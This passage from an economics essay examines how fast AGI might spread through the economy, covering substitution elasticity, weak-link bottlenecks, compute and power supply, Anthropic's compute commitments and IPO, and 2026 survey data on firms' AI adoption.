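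Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function. For an economy with n equally important tasks,

Y = [(Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r) ÷ n]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here Y is output, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that people or machines do. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an endless supply of one cannot replace another. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

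Y = n ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ)

With ten tasks that each start at 1, output is also 1. If AI speeds up five of them without limit, their fractions shrink toward zero and output approaches 10 ÷ 5, or 2. If AI speeds up nine without limit, output approaches 10.

The same formula shows what AI would earn. Suppose output is worth $100 at first, and people earn $50 for the five tasks that AI then takes over. AI does a hundred times as much of each, and total output rises to $198. But the work AI does is now so plentiful that it earns only about $2 for it, and the other $196 goes to the people who do the remaining five tasks. This is another reason the world's $50 trillion wage bill overstates what AI companies could earn.

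In the example so far, displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, output rises much more. The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case.

| Tasks that AI speeds up without limit | σ | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
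| Nine tenths | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Nine tenths | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |

The results range from 1.3 to 100, so a forecast depends heavily on σ and on whether an accountant can become a nurse.

### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer calculates almost instantly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate.

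In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how much weak links matter. They set σ at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. They also found that the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, although computing power had grown enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it.

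Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited machine productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. That assumes the displaced office workers produce nothing else. If they all moved successfully into the remaining jobs, the formula gives a rise of about 48 per cent. That gain would be very large, but if it took twenty years, growth would be well short of explosive.

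Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent in 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 per cent by 2040, but expects at least 30 per cent himself because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

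The historical part of the work rests on weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period. Based on those estimates, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across private business. If automation had gone half as fast, that minimum would be only 0.1 points.

### When one task spoils the rest

Weak links can also exist inside a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses a type of model named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The model multiplies together the quality of each task in a job, so one badly done task spoils the whole. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide between the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker can spend longer on the others.

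Suppose a consultant divides six hours a day equally between research, analysis and client meetings, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. The value of her day's work, in hundreds of dollars, is the product of the three qualities, or 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If an AI does the research at quality 3, she has three hours for each of the other two tasks, and the work is worth 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the AI also does the analysis at quality 3, she can spend all six hours on client meetings, and the work is worth 3 × 3 × 6 = 54.

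Suppose each AI tool costs $2,000 a day. The first alone adds only $1,900, so it isn't worth buying. The two together add $4,600 and cost $4,000, so the firm should buy both. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once in this way, even if AI improves smoothly. So a firm might use no AI for years and then adopt a lot of it.

They also find that workers' pay can rise under partial automation. Replacing the consultant with a third AI of quality 3 would cut the value of the firm's work from $5,400 to $2,700 a day, so she now adds $2,700, more than three times what her whole day's work was worth before. But an AI that could run the meetings at quality 7 would raise the total to $6,300 without her. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. He adds that a profession that becomes more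 productive may still need fewer people if customers do not want much more of its work.

A task may also stop being a bottleneck before AI does it as well as people do. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that a firm can save money by giving AI a step that humans do better, if AI already does the steps around it. Presumably this is because passing work to a person and back is costly. They find that AI is indeed more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones. Bottlenecks also attract investment. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms put more capital into tasks for which they have little data, and machines can eventually take over every task, even if all are essential.

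### Does a bottleneck mean that AGI has not arrived?

Cunningham, whose definition of AGI includes physical work, replies that any such bottleneck would exist only before AGI. Jones and Tonetti's equations support him. In them, once machines can do every task, output depends only on capital, which people can keep adding to, and growth explodes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when machines will be able to do the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of hard tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

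A Forecasting Research Institute survey asked experts to imagine AI surpassing people in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected growth to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than under slow AI progress, which puzzles Cunningham. The word "most" may explain some of their caution, because a small share of unautomated tasks can hold back all the others. An AGI limited to knowledge work would leave a much larger share unautomated, and Cunningham's reply does not apply to it.

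His reply also doesn't cover inputs that aren't tasks. No number of people can make more land or put more copper in the ground, so an AI with every human ability can't either. The Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, makes this point about land and natural resources. Time can also be a limit. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength, however many builders there are.

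These limits could still be a long way off. Suppose land, energy and minerals account for a tenth of all spending, their supply never increases, and everything else becomes unlimited. If σ is 0.5, output could rise tenfold before it stopped growing, which would take almost nine years at 30 per cent growth a year. If σ is 0.3, output could rise only 2.7 times, which would take less than four years at the same rate. A fixed supply of resources could therefore allow several years of explosive growth, and AGI could ease the limits by finding ways to use less copper or by building more solar panels. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite such limits rarely calculate how soon they would bind. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu count land, energy and capital among the main reasons to doubt that growth will explode.

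### How many AI workers could there be?

AI workers need chips to run on. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had more computing power than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is also Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate for the human brain. If AGI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, those chips could have run about 15 million AI workers. On the higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second, they could have run about 1.5 million.

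Both figures are rough. A chip can run around the clock, about four times as long as a full-time employee works. But Epoch AI notes that AI chips also do many other tasks, such as choosing what people see online and generating images. Nobody knows how efficient the first AGI would be, and it might need hundreds of chips.

Computing capacity is growing so fast that even large errors in the estimates would shift the dates by only a few years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 15 million H100 equivalents would become 100 million by January 2028, about two years earlier than Cunningham assumed. They would reach 3.5 billion, roughly the number of human workers in the world, in less than six years. If each AI worker needed ten chips instead of one, it would take about two and a half years longer to reach 100 million or 3.5 billion AI workers.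 Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year.

Such growth may not last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Chips also need buildings and electricity. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It cost $35 billion and has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. That works out at $50,000 and about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that an AI worker would cost $15,000, which covered only the chips. If the cost is $50,000 and people still save a fifth of output, their formula gives growth of about 13 per cent a year instead of 30.

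At New Carlisle's cost and power use per H100 equivalent, 100 million AI workers using one each would cost $5 trillion and need about 160 gigawatts, around a third of average US electricity use. An AI workforce of 3.5 billion would need 5,500 gigawatts, more than the world's present electricity supply. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would reduce these figures. In July 2026, AI already drew tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compared to the power use of New York state.

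A shortage of compute would raise the price of AI labour far above its cost. Suppose AGI could do 100 million people's jobs but there were only enough chips to replace 15 million of them. Firms would bid up the price of chips until only the 15 million most valuable uses were worth paying for. The market-research company with the easy task, for example, expected to pay $1.5 million a year for AI that replaced $15 million of analysts' work. If a shortage raised the price to $12 million, the company would save only $3 million a year and take more than three years to recover its $10 million integration cost, instead of nine months. A firm whose workers earned less might not switch until the shortage eased.

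Most of the profit would then go to whoever supplied the scarce chips, memory or electricity.

### How long shortages last

High profits give those suppliers a strong reason to expand. If one $50,000 chip installation could replace an analyst who costs $150,000 a year, it would pay for itself in about four months. Buyers could afford several times the present price, and suppliers could afford overtime, spare equipment and factories they might not need for long. How quickly this spending eased the shortage would depend on which input was scarce.

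The fastest way to get more of a scarce input is to outbid other buyers. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce, and phones and computers became more expensive. But once AI uses half of the supply of a product, outbidding everyone else can at most double its share. AI compute has been doubling about every nine months, so at that pace AI would be using the entire supply in less than a year.

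After that, someone has to build more factories, and a large memory or processor factory usually takes two to four years to build and equip. Making the most advanced processors also requires machines that print tiny circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. AGI could get more out of existing factories by designing better chips and finding production faults sooner, but ASML and its suppliers would still have to make and test the machines for new factories.

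The time needed to add power varies more. A developer can put gas turbines or solar panels and batteries next to a data centre in a year or two if the equipment is available, while a long power line can take a decade because of permits and objections from landowners. A new copper mine often takes even longer. AI developers have so far secured enough power to keep building bigger sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

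Robots would probably take longest to catch up with demand, because the industry is starting so small. Factories worldwide have been installing about half a million industrial robots a year, most of them arms that repeat a few movements. If production of more capable robots started at half a million a year and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in seven to eight years. Car companies could shorten this by converting their plants. They make about 90 million vehicles a year, and a robot needs far less metal than a car. During the Second World War, American car makers switched to tanks and aircraft within about a year, though the government was buying everything they made and had stopped them from making cars.

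If investors paid for the expansion, shortages could therefore ease within months for software and over perhaps a decade for physical work. The supply of machines is a good reason to expect AGI to reach offices well before kitchens and building sites, but it gives little reason to expect the spread to take fifty years.

### Who would buy the output?

Firms also need customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas asks who would buy the extra output if AGI replaced most workers, in both physical and office jobs, and wages collapsed. He uses an example suggested by Cunningham, in which 100 workers on an island catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all pick coconuts, and everyone can be better off. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants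 only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 items, but they make only 200 because nobody will pay for more.

Imas illustrates this with a calculation in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20. Together they also spend a basic $38, whatever their income. At first, workers receive 60 per cent of income, so people spend 62 cents of the average extra dollar, and output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = $100. After AGI, workers receive only 5 per cent of income, and average spending out of each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Prices fall by 30 per cent, but people already have most of what they want, so basic spending rises only to $40. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about $52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

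The fall in output depends on basic spending rising only slightly. If cheaper goods led people to raise that spending from $38 to more than about $77, output would rise. Imas himself doubts that people would run out of things to want. Air travel, air conditioning and video games all created spending that earlier generations had not imagined, and rich owners might pay a great deal for a longer life.

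The calculation also leaves out investment. Owners who don't spend their income on fish can spend it on data centres, power stations and robots, and building these employs people and machines. Imas estimates that investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent to prevent a fall. He considers this unrealistic unless there were many more profitable projects, and warns that interest rates may not be able to fall far enough to encourage them. But AGI would create such projects. As long as compute, electricity and robots were scarce, adding more of them would earn a high return, so owners would have good reason to invest even at high interest rates. The danger of a fall would be greater later, when owners had built most of what they wanted and still did not want to consume more.

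Automation could also leave an economy with too little saving. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people's savings from their wages pay for machines. When better software lowers wages, the young save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below where it started. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to react.

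Imas concludes that AGI probably would not shrink the economy, but that weak demand could slow its growth. His preferred remedy is to give everyone a share of capital through a public fund that pays dividends, as Alaska's does from its oil money. People could not sell their shares, so they would keep an income even without a job. This would support both spending and investment, and it might reduce workers' opposition to automation.

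Weak demand would slow growth more than it would slow the adoption of AGI. The 100 analysts at the market-research company buy almost none of its reports, so the company loses almost no sales by replacing them. If its customers became poorer because other firms were also replacing workers, it would have less reason to expand but even more reason to cut costs.

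## Why might investors who expect AGI still hold back?

A company that fully expects AGI may still spend far less than the eventual profits would justify, because it could go bankrupt before they arrive. It has to order data centres long before it knows how fast customers will take up AI, and it has to pay for them even if the customers come late. The imaginary planner in Epoch AI's GATE model, who would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, cannot go bankrupt.

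### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025, to roughly $10 billion a year. His problem was that he already had to decide how much compute to have in 2027, because reserving and building a data centre takes a year or two.

If a company's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company sure of this could order $1 trillion of compute a year. Amodei assumes a five-year commitment, which would make the order worth $5 trillion. But if revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach only $250 billion by then, and the company would owe $750 billion a year more than it earned. This would ruin the company, even though hardly any company has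 ever grown fivefold two years running. Amodei thinks even $800 billion in revenue would not save it.

His hunch was that AGI would arrive within a year or two, but he wouldn't have been surprised if it took a year or two longer. He allowed another one to five years after AGI for revenue to reach the trillions. The two delays add up, and either one alone could bankrupt a company that had ordered compute for the earliest date.

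A delay in revenue is dangerous partly because lenders cannot tell it from revenue that will never come. Suppose revenue is still $100 billion a year when the $1 trillion bill arrives, and takes another year to reach $1 trillion. The company would be up to $900 billion short for that year, though it could hope to repay lenders as revenue kept growing. Lenders would also struggle to find that much money. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the company in the example would need up to about eleven times as much.

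It could try to sell its spare compute, but if customers were slow to adopt AI everywhere, other developers would be selling theirs too.

### When a profit means too little compute

Amodei also described a simplified AI developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It plans to use half to train new models and half to serve customers, and each dollar spent on serving supports three dollars of revenue. If it predicts demand correctly, it has $150 billion in revenue and $50 billion in profit, ignoring salaries and other costs. The table extends his example to other levels of demand.

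| What customers want to buy | Compute used to serve them | Compute left for training | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | −$40 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $200 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | +$100 billion |

A developer that underestimates demand makes a lot of money but has little compute left for its next model, while one that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of compute for research. Patel asked why a developer that believed in fast progress would not put much more than half of its compute into training. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. Raising the share from 50 to 70 per cent gives the developer only 1.4 times as much training compute and a slightly better model, so the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving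 customers or hiring engineers.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 did not match the table. Revenue rose by about 47 per cent, to $17.0 billion, but compute costs rose by about 77 per cent. The company went from a $974 million operating profit in the previous quarter to a $567 million operating loss, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to compute rented for short periods. Unlike the simplified developer, a real one can sometimes get more compute during the year, and may give up its profit to do so.

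### Would a country of geniuses justify the risk?

Patel didn't think this caution fitted Amodei's forecasts. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a true "country of geniuses", since the AIs could start their own companies or work on better AI. He thought that if AGI was one to three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. To him, Amodei seemed to be spending more like someone who expected trillions in revenue in ten years.

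Amodei rejected this. He found it hard to imagine AI revenue failing to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In his slow case, AGI arrives in 2028 with revenue in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. He also said that the world could not produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. He doubted that a company would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion, and said that being wrong by a year could destroy it.

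He pointed out that the industry as a whole was already building on the scale Patel had in mind. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and roughly triple that figure each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Many companies together could therefore make an investment that would be reckless for one of them.

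Patel is right that Amodei's caution reveals doubt, but he may doubt when AGI will arrive rather than how fast customers will adopt it. In one of Amodei's examples, a company is ruined because it ordered compute expecting AGI in mid-2027, but AGI arrived in mid-2028. A developer's caution about buying compute is therefore poor evidence that it expects AI to spread slowly.

Investors' caution could slow diffusion, though probably not for long. Suppose developers have bought enough compute to earn $250 billion a year, and AGI then creates demand worth $1 trillion a year. Three quarters of that demand would have to wait for new data centres, but investors could now see that the customers exist. If chips and power were available, the wait would be a year or two. A shortage of either could make it longer, but a lack of investor confidence would no longer be the cause.

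### What companies have promised to pay

In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven compute contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of that, or about $441 billion. The total grew in later versions of the prospectus. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion was due within twelve months of the end of September and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

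Some of these promises are much firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total even if it never uses the capacity, though it can cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The notice period means that only about $4 billion is certain at any one time.

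Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Many can use less or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and in June they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so Anthropic could be hurt if a few of them cut back or left. It now offers discounts to businesses that commit to minimum payments for several years. This shifts part of the risk to those customers, who have to pay even if their staff are slow to use the AI.

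Even so, Anthropic is far from the bet that Amodei said would ruin it. The compute payments due by the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. Its run-rate revenue (third-quarter revenue multiplied by four) was about $68 billion, so revenue has to grow by a little over half to cover the average compute bill, and by more to cover its other costs. Before it sold shares, it also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice what it owed over the following year. In December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a rate it expects to beat nine times out of ten.

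The largest technology companies are spending much more. Sarma and colleagues put the combined AI investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year, based on plans for 2025. The same four companies' plans for 2026, reported by Fortune in October of that year, add up to as much as $740 billion. The total in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) covers future commitments by these companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means their businesses bring in less cash than they spend on expansion and they have to borrow or use savings to cover the difference.

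Companies that build data centres depend partly on payments promised by AI developers. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19 per cent of the future business that Amazon's cloud customers have signed up for. If Anthropic could not pay because its customers came later than expected, Amazon would be left with data centres it had built for Anthropic.

### Why rivals may spend more than they think wise

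Competition can push a company to spend more than its own forecast justifies. Suppose a search company sees a 25 per cent chance that large demand for AGI will arrive by 2028. New data centres would cost $100 billion and earn $200 billion if the demand arrived, but nothing otherwise. They would earn $50 billion on average, so a company without rivals would not build them.

Now suppose a rival is building data centres. If the demand arrives and only the rival can meet it, the company expects to lose its existing business, which is worth $400 billion. Building would protect that business. Because the demand may not arrive, this protection is worth $100 billion on average. The company also expects $25 billion from new earnings, which it would have to share with the rival. The data centres are now worth $125 billion in total, so the company builds them even though it is no more optimistic about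 AGI than before. The rival can reason in the same way.

Sarma and colleagues think fear of this kind may explain part of the spending, since falling behind a competitor that reached AGI first could be catastrophic. Patel made a similar point when Amodei asked what a company would gain by spending $1 trillion instead of $300 billion, replying that it would gain a lot if its competitor was spending $1 trillion. The argument is stronger for Google or Microsoft, which could cover the losses from a mistake with other profits, than for a developer that a mistake would put out of business. Amodei suspects that some competitors don't understand the risks they are taking, although he has an obvious interest in presenting his own company as more careful.

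### What the money reveals about expectations

This spending can be read as a forecast by people who will lose money if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues give that forecast some weight, because no earlier wave of AI investment came close to this size. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a database of everyday knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

However, they warn that the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts. A bold forecast helps a company justify its spending, and the spending makes the forecast look more credible, so the two are not independent evidence. The biggest companies may also have few other attractive uses for so much money. Investment can therefore make companies seem more confident about AGI than they are, or less confident if they fear bankruptcy.

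Share prices are just as hard to interpret. Before the sale, Tully reported an expected value for Anthropic of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares then rose on their first day, even though the main American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors who wanted a 10 per cent return could justify a value of $2 trillion if, from 2031, they were certain of a $300 billion profit every year, or saw a one in ten chance of $3 trillion a year and no profit otherwise. Investors who expect a very successful software company would therefore pay the same price as investors betting on something like AGI.

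Interest rates might be more informative, because they reflect the plans of everyone who saves or borrows. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people expected this, lenders could charge more. A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

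r = ρ + γ × g

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in what they consume, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, while growth of 20 per cent gives 21 per cent. If investors expected five ordinary years and then five years of 20 per cent growth, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 12 per cent above inflation. In 2025, ten-year American bonds paid about 2 per cent. Fear that AI would kill everyone should also raise rates, since there is little point in saving for a future that may not come. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low rates that markets did not expect either outcome soon.

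Their argument is about growth, so low rates do not show that investors think AGI is far away. Investors could expect AGI in 2028 and then thirty years of gradual adoption. They could also expect fast growth that mostly benefits other people. A worker who fears losing her job to AI has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. A trader who is sure that rates will rise can bet on it, but like Amodei, he can be right about what will happen and still lose everything by getting the year wrong.

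Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields on long-term American government bonds, including inflation-protected ones, fell around the releases of major AI models. By the formula above, investors must have lowered their expectations of growth or become less worried about disaster. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, interprets the same result as good news about AI. In his model, AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it, and the extra saving eventually lowers interest rates. Since two reasonable theories support opposite interpretations of the same fall, the bond market is weak evidence about how quickly AGI would spread.

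### Can a bubble leave something behind?

Caballero asks whether a boom can do lasting good even if investors have paid too much. His model has two possible long-run economies, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. The second can sustain itself because its wealthy owners save enough to maintain all the machines. But investors who judge returns correctly will never take the economy from the first to the second, because returns are too low until a great deal of AI capital has been built.

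Excessive optimism can carry the economy across. Suppose investors believe that AI will earn 6 percentage points a year more than it really will. They invest heavily, and disappointing results gradually correct them. In the model, the mistaken belief shrinks according to

x = x₀ ÷ (1 + h × t)

where x₀ is the original error, t is time in years and h measures how fast investors learn. If h is 0.5, the error falls from 6 points to 3 after two years and to 2 after four. Meanwhile, the more capital they install, the less optimism the economy needs to keep going. If it still needs 2.5 points after two years, the boom continues. If it needs 3.5, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it began.

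If the boom lasts long enough, the economy keeps the capital even after share prices fall. Workers end up with higher wages, though a smaller share of income, and the investors who paid too much bear the losses. Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so we can't use the model to judge whether today's boom is big enough. The model also guarantees a self-sustaining AI economy only if people can put enough AI to work, and Caballero mentions organisations' ability to absorb AI as one possible limit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, a boom could end before there was enough use for the capital it had built.

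The model may overestimate what would remain. Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre, and companies usually expect to replace chips after five or six years. The optical cables that telephone companies laid in the 1990s lasted much longer. Many of those companies went bankrupt after 2000, but other businesses bought the cables cheaply and used them for years. The share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two thirds in 2005, despite the crash.

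An AI crash would affect diffusion differently depending on whether AGI already existed. A crash before AGI would leave developers with less money to train new models, so AGI would probably arrive later. Firms could spend the extra years learning to use the AI they had, so AGI might spread faster once it arrived.

If AGI did exist, it would outlast a crash. Creditors would take over bankrupt developers' data centres and could rent them out for little more than their running costs. Cheap compute would matter most for low-paid work that had not been worth automating. It would hardly affect the market-research company with the easy task, whose AI bill is already small.

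A shortage of loans could do more harm than high interest rates. If AGI did most of the conversion work, the company with the hard task could switch for $15 million and save $5.4 million a year, so it would still profit if it borrowed at 20 per cent interest. It would be unable to switch only if it had no savings and nobody would lend to it. The start-ups that Patel expects to overtake slow companies are more vulnerable, because they have no profits from an older business to fund their growth.

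## What does the use of AI up to 2026 show?

Investors can only guess how quickly firms would adopt AGI, but they have four years of evidence about the weaker AI sold since late 2022. Most American adults now use AI, and so do about a quarter of American firms. Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of firms using it. Yet surveys find almost no effect on total employment and only small gains in productivity. People disagree about whether the effects are small because firms have been slow to adopt AI or because AI has not been good enough.

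### People and firms

Employees adopted AI sooner than their employers did. In surveys from the end of 2025, about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work, but only 18 per cent of firms said they used any AI (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

Part of the difference comes from firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to extra questions the US Census Bureau asked businesses from November 2025 to February 2026. The 18 per cent of firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers. Some employees also used AI at firms that had not formally adopted it. Only about one business in ten answered, so the figures could be too high if firms that used AI were more likely to reply.

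Many employees use AI only occasionally. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28 per cent of American employees use it at least once a week. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they work with colleagues or how much mental effort their jobs take.

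Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares figures from the Census Bureau, the consultancy McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports another estimate, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives. The table uses the latest Census figure.

| Who took part | What counts as using AI | Date | Share |
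|---|---|---|---|
| American employers (Census Bureau) | Any use in the past two weeks | Late October 2026 | 25% |
| American businesses that pay through Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | The firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| 1,719 people in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Regular use in at least one part of the organisation | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

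The Census figure is the best guide to American firms in general. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the Ramp figure as the share of "all businesses", but that figure covers only Ramp's customers, who probably buy more software than most firms.

The Census Bureau has twice changed the question it asks businesses about their use of AI. At first it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of businesses reporting such use rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. It then began asking about AI used in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share on this wider measure rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October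 2026. Later that month an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

The logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn gives a rough estimate of the pace. If every firm eventually uses AI, the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent implies a b of about 0.5, and the share would take about nine years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, which is within the range of 4 to 12 years for corn. But a firm counts as an AI user even if someone there only asked a chatbot to edit an email, while a field planted with hybrid seed had switched completely.

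Firms have also been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) finds that about that share were using it by the end of June. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and slightly more than that did.

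### How much work they hand over

Most firms that use AI have given it only small parts of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 per cent of these firms use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 44 per cent of firms using AI in the same survey said it helped with work an employee already did, while only 10 per cent said it did a task that an employee used to do. Of that 10 per cent, 7 per cent said AI had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4 per cent two years earlier. Firms reporting such a large takeover make up roughly one in 750 American firms.

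Firms have mostly adopted AI without the complementary investment that earlier technologies needed. Of the firms using AI, 64 per cent said they had changed nothing about the business to use it. Another 15 per cent had trained staff, and 15 per cent had developed new ways of working.

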